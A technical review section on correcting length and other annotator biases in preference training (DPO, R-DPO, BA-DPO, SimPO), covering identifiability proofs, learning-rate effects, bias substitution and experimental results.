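The developer first declares an attribute that a program can detect, such as Markdown formatting, a woman's name in the signature, or greater length. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if the answer $y$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Annotator $k$ gets a bias parameter $\theta_k$, the log-odds that this annotator adds for an answer with the attribute. The loss is

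$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u + \theta_k \Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)$$

$\Delta$ is 1 if only the preferred answer has the attribute and −1 if only the rejected one has it. If both or neither have it, $\Delta$ is 0 and the pair counts as in plain DPO. The policy and the bias parameters train together, and only the policy is kept after training.

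Ferrara and colleagues describe BA-DPO as Clark and colleagues' bias-only construction applied to preference training. It needs no second network, and the strength of the bias can differ between annotators. Earlier bias-only methods didn't vary the strength this way because their datasets didn't record who gave each label.

The bias parameter $\theta$ can be the same for all annotators, free for each annotator, or written as $\theta_k = \bar\theta + \varepsilon_k$, a shared mean plus a personal deviation. The policy isn't given the annotator's identity, so it can't represent the deviations. The shared mean could end up in either the bias parameters or the policy.

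For length, an answer has the attribute if it contains at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. Each win for such an answer pushes $\theta$ up and each loss pushes it down, in proportion to the probability the current prediction gives the wrong label. If the policy never changed, $\theta$ would settle at the log-odds of the longer answer winning. In MultiPref the longer answer wins 73 per cent of these pairs, which gives log-odds of 0.99. Ferrara and colleagues call this the offline estimate, since it takes only counting. But the policy does change, and anything it learns that helps predict wins for long answers leaves less for $\theta$ to explain.

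### What the labels leave open

Suppose every annotator favours answers with the attribute by 1 log-odds. These answers could be better by 1 with no annotator bias, no better with a bias of 1, or better by 0.6 with a bias of 0.4. All of these explanations predict exactly the same labels.

In symbols, add $c\,\delta(y)$ to the reward of every answer and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias. The log-odds of a label become

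$$\big[r(y_w) + c\,\delta(y_w)\big] - \big[r(y_l) + c\,\delta(y_l)\big] + (\theta_k - c)\,\Delta = r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \theta_k \Delta$$

because the reward terms contribute $+c\Delta$ and the bias term contributes $-c\Delta$. The labels therefore can't determine $c$.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the labels do fix the differences between annotators:

1. The loss is strictly convex in the log-odds of each judgment. If two best fits gave different log-odds for some judgment, their average would have a lower loss than either, which is impossible. All best fits therefore predict the same log-odds.
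2. Take a pair in which one answer has the attribute, and two annotators who both judged it. The reward difference between the answers is the same for both annotators. If another best fit changes that difference by $c$ in favour of the attribute, it has to lower both biases by $c$.
3. If chains of such shared pairs connect all the annotators, every bias shifts by the same $c$, so the differences between them stay fixed.

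On artificial data with known biases, the parameters learned for individual annotators correlated with the true ones at 0.95 to 0.98. Preference labels can rank annotators by how much they favour an attribute, but they can't show which annotator, if any, has a bias of zero.

The same cancellation applies to a trainable $\alpha$ in R-DPO. Adding $c|y|$ to the reward and subtracting $c$ from $\alpha$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so an ideal fit reaches the same loss with any value of $\alpha$. But the resulting policies can be very different, because dividing by $\beta$ magnifies every change in the reward.

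More labels of the same kind don't help. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove the same result for AI judges, whose length bias researchers often estimate together with the quality of the answers. To check it numerically, they fixed the bias coefficient at different values and refitted the answers' qualities each time. In all 48 sets of verdicts, the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model explains the verdicts, was the same to four decimal places, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Such a fit can still return a single number, but that number comes from the prior, the assumption about likely values that the researcher makes beforehand. Their own prior treats quality as unrelated to length, so the fit counts nearly everything that correlates with length as bias.

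### How training settles the split

At the start of BA-DPO training, the policy equals the reference model and all bias parameters are zero. Training on the labels then moves both the policy and $\theta$ towards the attribute. Once their combined prediction fits the labels, the loss does not depend on how that prediction is split between them, so the split depends on which moved faster.

Ferrara and colleagues trained $\theta$ with a learning rate of 0.01, much higher than the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ they used for the smaller policy. They used Adam, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step if its gradient keeps the same sign. $\theta$ could therefore go from 0 to 0.8 in about 80 of the 1,000 training steps, before the policy had changed much. They call this anchoring to the reference, because the policy is supposed to keep the reference model's tendency to use the attribute.

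The clearest evidence that speed matters comes from the two ways Ferrara and colleagues wrote the individual biases. Free parameters and a shared mean with deviations can describe the same 227 annotators equally well, but the free parameters removed only 17 per cent of DPO's lengthening, while the shared mean removed 54 per cent. Every judgment of a pair with unequal lengths updates the shared mean, but only one of the free parameters. With annotator identities assigned at random, the free parameters still removed 16 per cent, so knowing who had judged what made no difference to the policy.

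The policy's own learning rate matters too, although Ferrara and colleagues tested this on names in signatures and not on length. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with LoRA. When they raised its learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the share of DPO's shift that BA-DPO removed fell from 93 to 72 per cent for names associated with women, and from 84 to 55 per cent for names associated with Black people. They explain that the faster-learning policy picked up part of the bias before $\theta$ had grown.

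A developer who watched only $\theta$ would have missed this. For names associated with women, $\theta$ ended at 0.68 in the slower run and 0.67 in the faster one, while the policy's probability of using such a name rose from 0.53 to 0.64. That rise is 0.45 in the policy's log-odds, which corresponds to 0.045 in implicit reward with $\beta = 0.1$. A large difference in what the policy writes can therefore correspond to a difference in the bias parameter that is too small to notice.

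### Why length has no natural target

The developer can also settle the split by stating how often the policy should use the attribute. If the reference model uses it with probability $p$ and the target is $t$, the required shift in reward is

$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The 8-billion-parameter reference model signed with a woman's name with probability 0.465. With $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of only 0.014 raises this to one half. One half is a defensible target for a name in a signature, because the name can change without affecting the rest of the answer or its quality.

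No comparable number exists for length. Some questions need one word and others several pages. BA-DPO's attribute, being 1.5 times as long as the other answer, is defined only for pairs of answers. A developer could choose a target average in tokens, but that would be a product decision, not a correction of the annotators. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, who built a learned length correction for reward models, leave open whether human preferences are independent of length.

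Ferrara and colleagues therefore consider the reference model the only sensible anchor for length. But it isn't neutral, because it learned to imitate the preferred answers, which were more often the longer ones. The reference model may already have some of the preference for length, and BA-DPO doesn't remove that part.

### Results for length

The table shows how much of DPO's added length BA-DPO removed on MultiPref and how much preference for length remained. The held-out gap, in percentage points, measures the remaining preference. Intervals are 95 per cent over three seeds.

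| Model and version | Average tokens | Added length removed | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, DPO | 384.5 | – | 12.6 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen 0.5B, pooled | 341.3 | 45 per cent | 1.9 ± 4.5 |
| Qwen 0.5B, shared mean | 335.3 | 51 per cent | 0.1 ± 3.2 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 378.2 | – | 9.5 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 8B, pooled | 343.9 | 50 per cent | 3.4 ± 3.2 |
| Llama 8B, shared mean | 346.9 | 46 per cent | 4.6 ± 1.3 |

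BA-DPO removed about half of the added length on both Qwen and Llama. The gap was close to zero for Qwen, and for Llama it was still above zero but much smaller than under DPO. R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.005$ had made the gap negative on both models. BA-DPO gave similar results on a third model, Mistral-7B, where it removed 48 to 52 per cent of the added length and left gaps of 4 to 5 points. Removing half may be enough, because nobody knows how much of the added length was useful.

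The learned bias was 0.77 to 0.81 for Qwen, 0.69 to 0.71 for Llama and 0.61 to 0.66 for Mistral, all below the offline estimate of 0.99. Ferrara and colleagues point out that the offline estimate counts every win of a longer answer as bias, so $\theta$ could be lower because the policy learned to attribute some of those wins to other features of the answers. But $\theta$ would also be lower if the policy had learned to favour length. Llama and Mistral, which have the lower values, also have the larger gaps. That fits both explanations, since they may have learned more about the useful content of long answers or kept more of the bias.

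Ferrara and colleagues also started the bias parameter at 0.99 to test whether the policy takes over the bias. The pooled value fell to 0.84, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 when it started at zero, and the shared mean fell to 0.78, compared with 0.67 to 0.72. Neither value fell close to zero, whereas the bias expert's weight in the learned-mixin sometimes did.

This warm-start test is weaker than it looks, because it changed the starting value of $\theta$ but not the starting policy. $\theta$ moved so fast that the runs had probably become similar before the policy had changed much. Starting from a policy that already favours length would be a harder test. The results also didn't fully converge. Answers from the single pooled run that started at 0.99 averaged 329.5 tokens, about 10 fewer than those from the pooled runs that started at zero.

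### A step instead of a slope

A learned value of 0.8 can't replace an $\alpha$ of 0.005, because the two numbers have different units. BA-DPO's length term is a step that adds the whole 0.8 once the longer answer reaches 1.5 times the length of the shorter one, and nothing before that. R-DPO's term grows linearly with the number of tokens. The table compares their predictions when the shorter answer has 200 tokens, assuming that word and token counts grow in proportion.

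| Longer answer | BA-DPO, $\theta = 0.8$ | R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| 280 tokens | 50 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 300 tokens | 69 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 400 tokens | 69 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 800 tokens | 69 per cent | 95 per cent |

The step is closer to the MultiPref labels for large gaps, where the longer answer's win rate levels off at 74 per cent. It does worse just below the threshold, because the longer answer already wins 65 per cent of pairs between 1.25 and 1.5 times the length. Lowering the threshold would leave fewer comparisons from which the policy could learn about quality alone. If every longer answer counted as long, there would be almost none, because 99.5 per cent of comparisons would involve the bias parameter, compared with 58.7 per cent at a threshold of 1.5 times.

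*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a legal benchmark, offers some further support for a step. Practising lawyers compared documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. The lawyers preferred it in 64.0 per cent of the pairs with the smallest gaps in length and 65.7 per cent of those with the largest, with slightly higher rates in between. They may have reacted more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was, although quality varied along with length in these pairs.

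Defining length relative to a partner also creates a small exception to the theorem. Suppose annotators compare answers of 100, 200 and 400 words with one another. A step of 1 adds 1 to the log-odds of the longer answer in each of the three pairs. A reward can't produce the same effect, because if the 200-word answer scores 1 above the shortest and the 400-word answer scores 1 above the 200-word one, the longest must score 2 above the shortest. Comparisons that form a closed loop like this could separate the bias from the reward, but only if the annotators' bias is a step. MultiPref averages about two comparisons per prompt, too few for a loop of three.

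### Fixed or learned

A fixed coefficient is easy to check against the labels, and the policy can't change it during training. But nothing corrects a bad choice, such as a value copied from a dataset with much shorter answers.

A learned parameter adapts to the dataset and to the attribute, which makes such an error much less likely, and the developer doesn't have to convert between units. But it can't determine how much of the shared preference is bias. By default, BA-DPO assigns most of it to bias by letting $\theta$ move first. The developer still chooses the split, but through learning rates, the form of the parameters and the reference model, none of which looks like a claim about the annotators. Someone who believes that half of the preference for long answers is justified has no obvious way to build that belief into BA-DPO.

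As a compromise, a developer could fit the bias parameter in a trial run, multiply it by the share of it they consider bias, and freeze the result for the real run. With a learned value of 0.8 and a share of one half, the frozen value would be 0.4. The data would set the scale, and the contested judgment would be visible as a single number. This would also bring back the two-stage recipe of Clark and colleagues.

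### Evidence from outside the labels

That share has to come from some other source, and a wrong guess can make the results worse. Xu and colleagues corrected an AI judge for length and formatting, using human verdicts to fit the coefficients. On a set of pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive, the correction raised the judge's agreement with the human verdicts from 58 to 86 per cent. On a set of news summaries where people rated longer summaries higher, a length correction made without such verdicts reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52 to 43 per cent.

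If annotators compare a short and a long version of the same content, their preference can't come from a difference in content. Xu and colleagues built such pairs from 8 to 40 base texts, adding clauses that sounded authoritative but said nothing new. Their model assigned both versions the same quality, so quality cancelled out and the comparison measured the bias directly. The log-likelihood, which had been flat, now had a clear peak that became sharper as they added texts.

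These pairs would not be enough for BA-DPO as it stands. Its policy can give the two versions different scores, so the labels would still determine only the sum of that score difference and the annotators' bias. The developer has to add the assumption that both versions are equally good, for instance by measuring how often annotators choose the longer one and fixing the bias at the corresponding log-odds.

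Making the pairs is also hard, because lengthening an answer can add information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to lengthen answers and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. In the paper's example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains new advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. The sample is also small for this purpose, since with 100 pairs an estimate near even odds has a standard error of about 0.2 log-odds, which is large compared with learned values of 0.6 to 0.8.

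Rewriting also changes other things, such as typing errors. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. To study length, it would lengthen a short answer, shorten the result, and compare the two rewritten versions, since both would have their errors fixed. The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. That is doubtful for length, because shortening tends to drop facts and lengthening tends to add them.

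The kind of extra text also matters. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the version with elaborate but empty clauses but penalized obvious filler. A bias measured with one kind of padding could therefore have the wrong sign for another.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest instead using a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. Setting $\theta_k = 0$ for these annotators would determine everyone else's bias through the pairs they judged in common. The set may need to be larger than "small" suggests, because measuring a preference of about 1 log-odds with a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly 500 judgments of pairs with unequal lengths.

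Finding such annotators may be harder than paying for their time. Yang and colleagues had 12 of their lawyers judge 300 pairs again after a model rewrote the weaker document to be longer than the better one. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, being longer added about 0.56 to a document's log-odds of winning with these experts. But the longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues say their experiment doesn't separate length bias from substance.

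Trusted labels can also help with the easier decision of whether to correct at all. Xu and colleagues turn the correction on only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With 10 or more labels, this rule never turned on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But even with 40 labels, it turned on a useful correction only 59 per cent of the time.

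Separate measures of quality could help where experts agree on what matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) collected preferences between medical answers and also scored the answers for safety. The preferred answers were systematically longer even when they weren't safer. But a safety score doesn't cover everything a reader values in a medical answer, so a preference for length that safety doesn't explain isn't necessarily bias.

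For questions with checkable answers, training can adjust a length penalty without preference labels. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) does this in reinforcement learning. It raises the penalty while the model's accuracy stays at or above a reference level, such as its accuracy before shortening, and lowers the penalty when accuracy falls below it. The resulting coefficient shows how strongly training can penalize length without losing correct answers. It does not measure annotators' length bias.

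## What the length term costs

The length expert's only input is a difference in token counts, so even a well-chosen coefficient can penalize text the reader needs. Researchers have also argued that dividing by length encourages a different shortcut, and that correcting for length can strengthen other biases. SimPO has a further drawback because it drops the reference model along with DPO's summed reward.

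### Padding and proof steps

Two mathematics prompts might each have a pair of answers that differ by 200 tokens. In one pair, the extra tokens restate the question and repeat the conclusion, while in the other they cover a case the proof needs. R-DPO applies the same length penalty to both. With $\alpha = 0.005$, each pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 if the annotator prefers the longer answer, compared with 0.50 in plain DPO. If a careless annotator prefers the incomplete proof, that pair starts with a weight of 0.73, so R-DPO amplifies the mistake.

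The policy has the text as input, so it can still learn that the missing case matters. Suppose annotators add 0.5 log-odds for 200 extra tokens, whatever those tokens contain, which is half of what the length expert adds. The table shows the best fit for three kinds of extra text.

| Extra 200 tokens | Value of the content | Log-odds in the labels | Policy's margin | Policy's prediction for the longer answer | Unbiased prediction |
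|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 38 per cent | 50 per cent |
| A helpful example | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 45 per cent | 57 per cent |
| A missing case in a proof | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 92 per cent | 95 per cent |

The policy still strongly prefers the complete proof, but it learns to leave out the helpful example. At a gap of 1,000 tokens, the length expert's log-odds grow to 5. If the annotators' bias stays at 0.5, the policy's margin for the complete proof is −1.5, so it prefers the shorter answer. A linear length term is therefore most dangerous when necessary content is long. A smaller coefficient or a cap on the gap reduces the danger, but the length expert still penalizes a proof as much as padding of the same length.

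One of the original R-DPO experiments may show such a loss. On the Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.05$, the length term lowered the win rate from about 56 per cent to about 45 and 44 per cent at the two strengths Park and colleagues tried. They called the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. With 256 answers per model, a fall of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors if the samples are independent. But this is one of a dozen comparisons (two tasks, three values of $\beta$ and two penalty strengths), each based on single training runs, so chance could still explain the fall. The judge may also have marked the summaries down just for being shorter.

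Reward models offer clearer evidence. Lamparth and colleagues summarize 2025 experiments in which Bu and colleagues tested two existing corrections, one that balances the lengths in the training pairs and one that splits the reward into a length part and a quality part. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Some loss on those prompts is unavoidable because the annotators' bias helped produce the labels. Still, a policy trained with the length-balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, and it lost 45 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and won 25 per cent. Bu and colleagues' own adaptive correction improved the policy, so the damage depends on the kind of correction.

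A length penalty could harm long reasoning, because a model may need extra tokens to check a step or try another approach. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that applying a length penalty throughout reinforcement learning made the model's reasoning collapse and its performance fall. The remedy in the title is to shorten answers only once they are right, but this requires a way to check correctness, which ordinary preference pairs don't provide.

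Shorter answers don't always do harm, however. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers by rewarding a high probability of the end-of-answer token where each training answer ended. The length-controlled win rate rose when this reward was moderate and fell when it was stronger. Training towards a token budget brought the average length close to the target, and a moderate strength again gave the best win rate. This metric may miss some lost content, but the result suggests that the model's usual answers contained text it could safely leave out.

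Extra length can also come with worse content. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which reinforcement learning lengthened a model's answers. Judges rated the answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. That result comes from a single training run. To tell whether shorter answers have lost padding or substance, a comparison has to include tasks where missing steps make the answer wrong.

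### The truncation shortcut

Gupta and colleagues argue that length normalization teaches models to end poor answers early instead of learning what is wrong with them. They start from a conjecture they call URSLA (uncertainty reduction with sequence length assertion), that for at least some coherent answers, the average negative log-probability per token falls as the answer gets longer. Since SimPO raises this average for rejected answers, they conclude that the policy can reduce the loss by making those answers shorter.

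The conjecture is weak, because a single suitable answer would satisfy it. To support it, Gupta and colleagues plot average uncertainty against length for answers in UltraFeedback, using the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For both models, the average falls as length increases. This is plausible, since the model has more context for predicting later tokens. But the plot compares different answers, and long ones may also contain more predictable material, such as lists and repeated terms.

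The rejected answer is a fixed text during a training step, so the policy can't shorten it, but it can make stopping more likely at some point inside the answer. This takes probability away from the token that actually follows. If the probability of stopping rises from almost zero to one half, that token's log-probability falls by 0.69. In a 200-token rejected answer, this raises SimPO's margin by 0.009 with $\beta = 2.5$ and would raise plain DPO's by 0.069 with $\beta = 0.1$.

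This route to early stopping therefore exists without length normalization and doesn't depend on the conjecture. But if the loss counts the end-of-answer token, it also lowers the probability of stopping where the rejected answer actually ends, which works against early stopping. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty for ending an answer before a target length $T$:

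$$\lambda\,P(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max(0,\,T-|y|)$$

Gupta and colleagues set $T$ to the length of the longest answer to the same prompt and apply the penalty to both preferred and rejected answers. On Mistral-7B, a larger $\lambda$ gave longer outputs, and a moderate value of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ gave the best trade-off between length and win rate. But discouraging a model from stopping should lengthen its answers whether or not it had learned the shortcut.

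The complete method also does well. On Llama-3-8B-Base, its main version had a length-controlled win rate of 25.6 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for SimPO. On Mistral-7B-Base, it had 22.8 per cent, compared with SimPO's 21.5. But it learns from several answers per prompt, which might explain the gains. A direct test would compare the probability of stopping inside rejected answers before and after training. The main experiments instead measured the lengths of newly generated answers.

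Earlier results don't suggest widespread truncation either. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO's answers were longer on average than DPO's in three of four settings. Truncation of poor answers might not show up in those averages, but the shortcut is still a hypothesis.

The plot does support the narrower claim that SimPO's score tends to favour longer answers before training begins. Gupta and colleagues also list LN-DPO among the affected methods, but LN-DPO gives every answer a score of zero at the start of training.

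### Shorter answers and lower accuracy

Bias substitution is the shift of optimization pressure from a corrected bias onto another feature. To look for it, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the training reward was

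$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

They trained models with penalty strengths $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds at each strength. Each of the 12 runs lasted 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. They then tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where the model had to give a factual answer and the probability that it was correct.

| | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
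|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60 per cent | 61 per cent | 61 per cent | 62 per cent |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56 per cent | 56 per cent | 52 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Average stated confidence | 81 per cent | 80 per cent | 82 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Chance of higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one | 71 per cent | 72 per cent | 71 per cent | 65 per cent |

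Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged. With $\lambda = 8$, accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by 4. All the changes at this strength were statistically significant except the one in MMLU accuracy. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too uncertain to show a clear effect. In a separate test of whether the model abandons correct answers when a user objects, neither strength produced a clear change.

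Lamparth and colleagues explain the result through hedging. Reward models often score confident answers higher than hedged ones, even when the hedged answer is correct. Hedging also takes words, so a length penalty further discourages it. They acknowledge that they did not test directly whether the policy had come to rely more on the reward model's bias toward confidence.

The numbers only partly fit that explanation. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at $\lambda = 0$ and by 43 points at $\lambda = 8$. Of this 19-point increase, 15 points come from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a length penalty can damage factual accuracy than that it makes a model express more confidence. It doesn't show why accuracy fell, and TriviaQA answers are already short, so there was little text to cut. The 95 per cent interval for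 accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ is also wide, from 29 to 52 per cent.

The policy could also exploit other features. An independent audit compared the same reward model with a stronger model acting as judge. For 10 of 17 candidate features, including invented supporting detail, the reward model favoured answers with the feature while the judge preferred answers without it. R-DPO trains on labelled pairs without a separate reward model, so its labels may contain different biases for the policy to exploit. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that a general knowledge test misses, but it doesn't measure that harm for R-DPO.

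### What a fixed test set can't reveal

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot reliably distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer. This is because the policy gives a different mix of answers after training, and the test set doesn't contain information about how features occur together in those answers.

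The proof is an example with three features, which one can read as length, expressed confidence and quality. The learned reward is their sum, and the correction removes length from it. In the test set, the three features are independent and have a variance of 1. In the reference model's answers, they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, also with variances of 1. If the reward gives the features weights $c$, the best policy has the same covariance and the mean

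$$\mu = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

Removing the weight on length therefore also changes every feature that correlates with length. If length has correlation $\rho_{LC}$ with confidence and $\rho_{LQ}$ with quality, confidence changes by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and quality by $-\rho_{LQ}/\beta$. The table uses $\beta = 1$ and four different reference models.

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
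|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another feature shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same test set, learned reward, correction and true quality for each answer, so any score computed from these is also the same.

The label "bias substitution" is somewhat misleading in this example because expressed confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues apply it to any shift in another spurious feature, in either direction. The proof also works with $\rho_{LC} = -0.5$, meaning that longer answers hedge more. Confidence then rises by 0.5, as the hedging explanation requires.

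The theorem shows that a fixed test set can mislead, but it doesn't show that one usually does. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the rank correlation between reward models' benchmark accuracy and the results of optimizing against them was 0.75 for picking the best of several answers and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. The theorem also relies on a test set that differs from the reference model's own answers. If the test answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is known, a tester can reweight them to estimate what the optimized policy would do, although the estimate becomes unreliable if that policy favours answers the reference model rarely writes.

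For example, Lamparth and colleagues corrected five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts by subtracting a fitted curve of reward against length. Across all answers, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among the 64 candidate answers to each prompt, from which the reward model had to choose, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For two of the five models, answers chosen with the corrected reward lost to those chosen with the original reward slightly more often than they won, even with length control. R-DPO avoids this particular error because its length term always compares two answers to the same prompt.

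An appendix extends the theorem to DPO when the correction is applied to the implicit reward after training, provided that constants depending only on the prompt don't affect the test score. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limitation for methods that change the loss and retrain, such as R-DPO, SamPO and SimPO, but don't give a separate proof. With a perfect fit, the example above would apply to R-DPO, with $\alpha = 1$ and length in the example's units.

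The remedy covers all these methods. A developer has to compare answers from the policies trained with and without the length term, measuring both their quality and other features that might have shifted. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on bias correction and found none that reported enough of these measurements to show that the correction had worked. Even this comparison covers only the features the developer chooses to measure.

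### Markdown and other shortcuts

The most direct evidence of substitution under R-DPO comes from Ferrara and colleagues, who measured Markdown formatting in their MultiPref runs. At $\alpha = 0.02$, answer length collapsed and the Markdown rate was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for DPO. They conclude that optimization pressure had moved from length to formatting.

That conclusion is based on one run with the smaller model. In the main experiment, the 95 per cent interval for DPO's Markdown rate across three seeds was plus or minus 0.05. To keep short answers from lowering the rate automatically, Ferrara and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the reference model's distribution of lengths. This is reasonable for small changes in length, but when the average answer is less than half as long as the reference model's, a few unusually long answers may count heavily.

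At $\alpha = 0.005$ there was no clear shift in the Markdown rate. With Qwen it was 0.634 for R-DPO and 0.618 for DPO, and with Llama it was almost identical for the two methods. But the held-out gap with Qwen, computed for Markdown instead of length, was 6.6 points for DPO and −3.9 for R-DPO, which suggests that R-DPO had weakened or reversed the preference for Markdown. This could happen if formatted answers tend to be longer. A length term may suppress a related bias at one value of $\alpha$ and strengthen it at another.

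Their artificial data on names in signatures show more clearly how two biases can be entangled. The annotators favoured names associated with women and with Black people. When BA-DPO corrected for both biases, the policy's probability of signing with a woman's name was 0.55, compared with 0.96 under DPO. When it corrected only for gender, that probability was 0.84, and the probability of a name associated with Black people stayed at 0.99. The policy concentrated on the names of Black women, so the uncorrected racial bias restored much of the gender bias. This was also a single run, but the experimenters had planted both biases themselves.

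Correcting for length also leaves other shortcuts in the data. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap way of making preference pairs. Two models answer every prompt, and the larger model's answer always counts as preferred. Any habit that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label. If the larger model uses a feature in a share $p$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $q$, a rule based on that feature alone has an accuracy of

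$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p-q|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bold text in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent, the rule is right 75 per cent of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce this accuracy, because the same two models write every pair.

Curci and colleagues trained on such data with LN-DPO's length-normalized loss. OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.1 points with data from single pairs of models, but rose by 4.8 points with data from many models and an AI judge. Yet the implicit reward was higher for the preferred answer much more often in the single-pair data, as one would expect if the policy had learned to recognize which model wrote an answer.

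Length can't explain all of this. The preferred answer was longer in more than 80 per cent of pairs in some datasets, but in only 44 and 48 per cent in two datasets made with OLMo models, and training on those two also gave poor results. On mathematics questions, a simple classifier that used formatting and ignored length scored a preferred answer above a rejected one 83 per cent of the time in one dataset and 100 per cent in another.

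This study shows that style shortcuts remain despite length normalization. It doesn't show that normalization strengthens them, because Curci and colleagues did not compare the results with an unnormalized loss. They also did not vary the formatting of the answers to test its effect directly. Instead, they drew the answers from nine models without using a judge, which improved the average score for three of the four models they trained. This fits their explanation, but the larger pool also changed the quality and content of the answers.

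### Training without a reference model

Unlike R-DPO and LN-DPO, SimPO has no reference model in its loss. This is a drawback because the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

Suppose both answers in a difficult pair have 300 tokens, and the starting model gives the preferred one an average log-probability of −1.3 and the rejected one −0.8. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, SimPO's margin starts at −2.65. To predict the label with 73 per cent probability, the policy has to raise the preferred answer's total log-probability by 438 relative to the rejected one's. LN-DPO with $\beta = 5$ requires a change of 60, and DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ requires only 10, because both measure change from the reference model and so start with a margin of zero.

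In practice, training usually stops long before SimPO fits such a pair. Meng and colleagues found a reasonably small KL divergence from the starting model, which they credit to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. But they measured it on preferred answers from held-out data, which can miss drift towards text that occurs only in the policy's own answers. They also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

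In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, SimPO's best run diverged about as much per token as DPO's. Dividing total divergence by average length gives 0.48 per token for SimPO, 0.46 for DPO and 0.41 for LN-DPO. SimPO's total was lower than DPO's because its responses were shorter on average.

The failures reported in 2025 occurred in online reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new answers and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tried the entropy bonus from their derivation of SimPO in this setting. The policy exploited the reward model, and its divergence from the starting model became unstable, even at very low learning rates. Training with a KL penalty remained stable. SimPO, by contrast, normally trains on a fixed set of answers, which limits how far the policy can exploit errors in a reward. The risk should be greater when developers repeat SimPO over several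 rounds with newly generated answers.

Lamparth and colleagues make this point theoretically. In analyzing implicit rewards, they assume that the policy's probability for any answer stays within fixed multiples of the reference model's, which SimPO doesn't guarantee. DPO also only partly limits drift from the reference model, because its margin doesn't change when the log-probabilities of both answers fall by the same amount.

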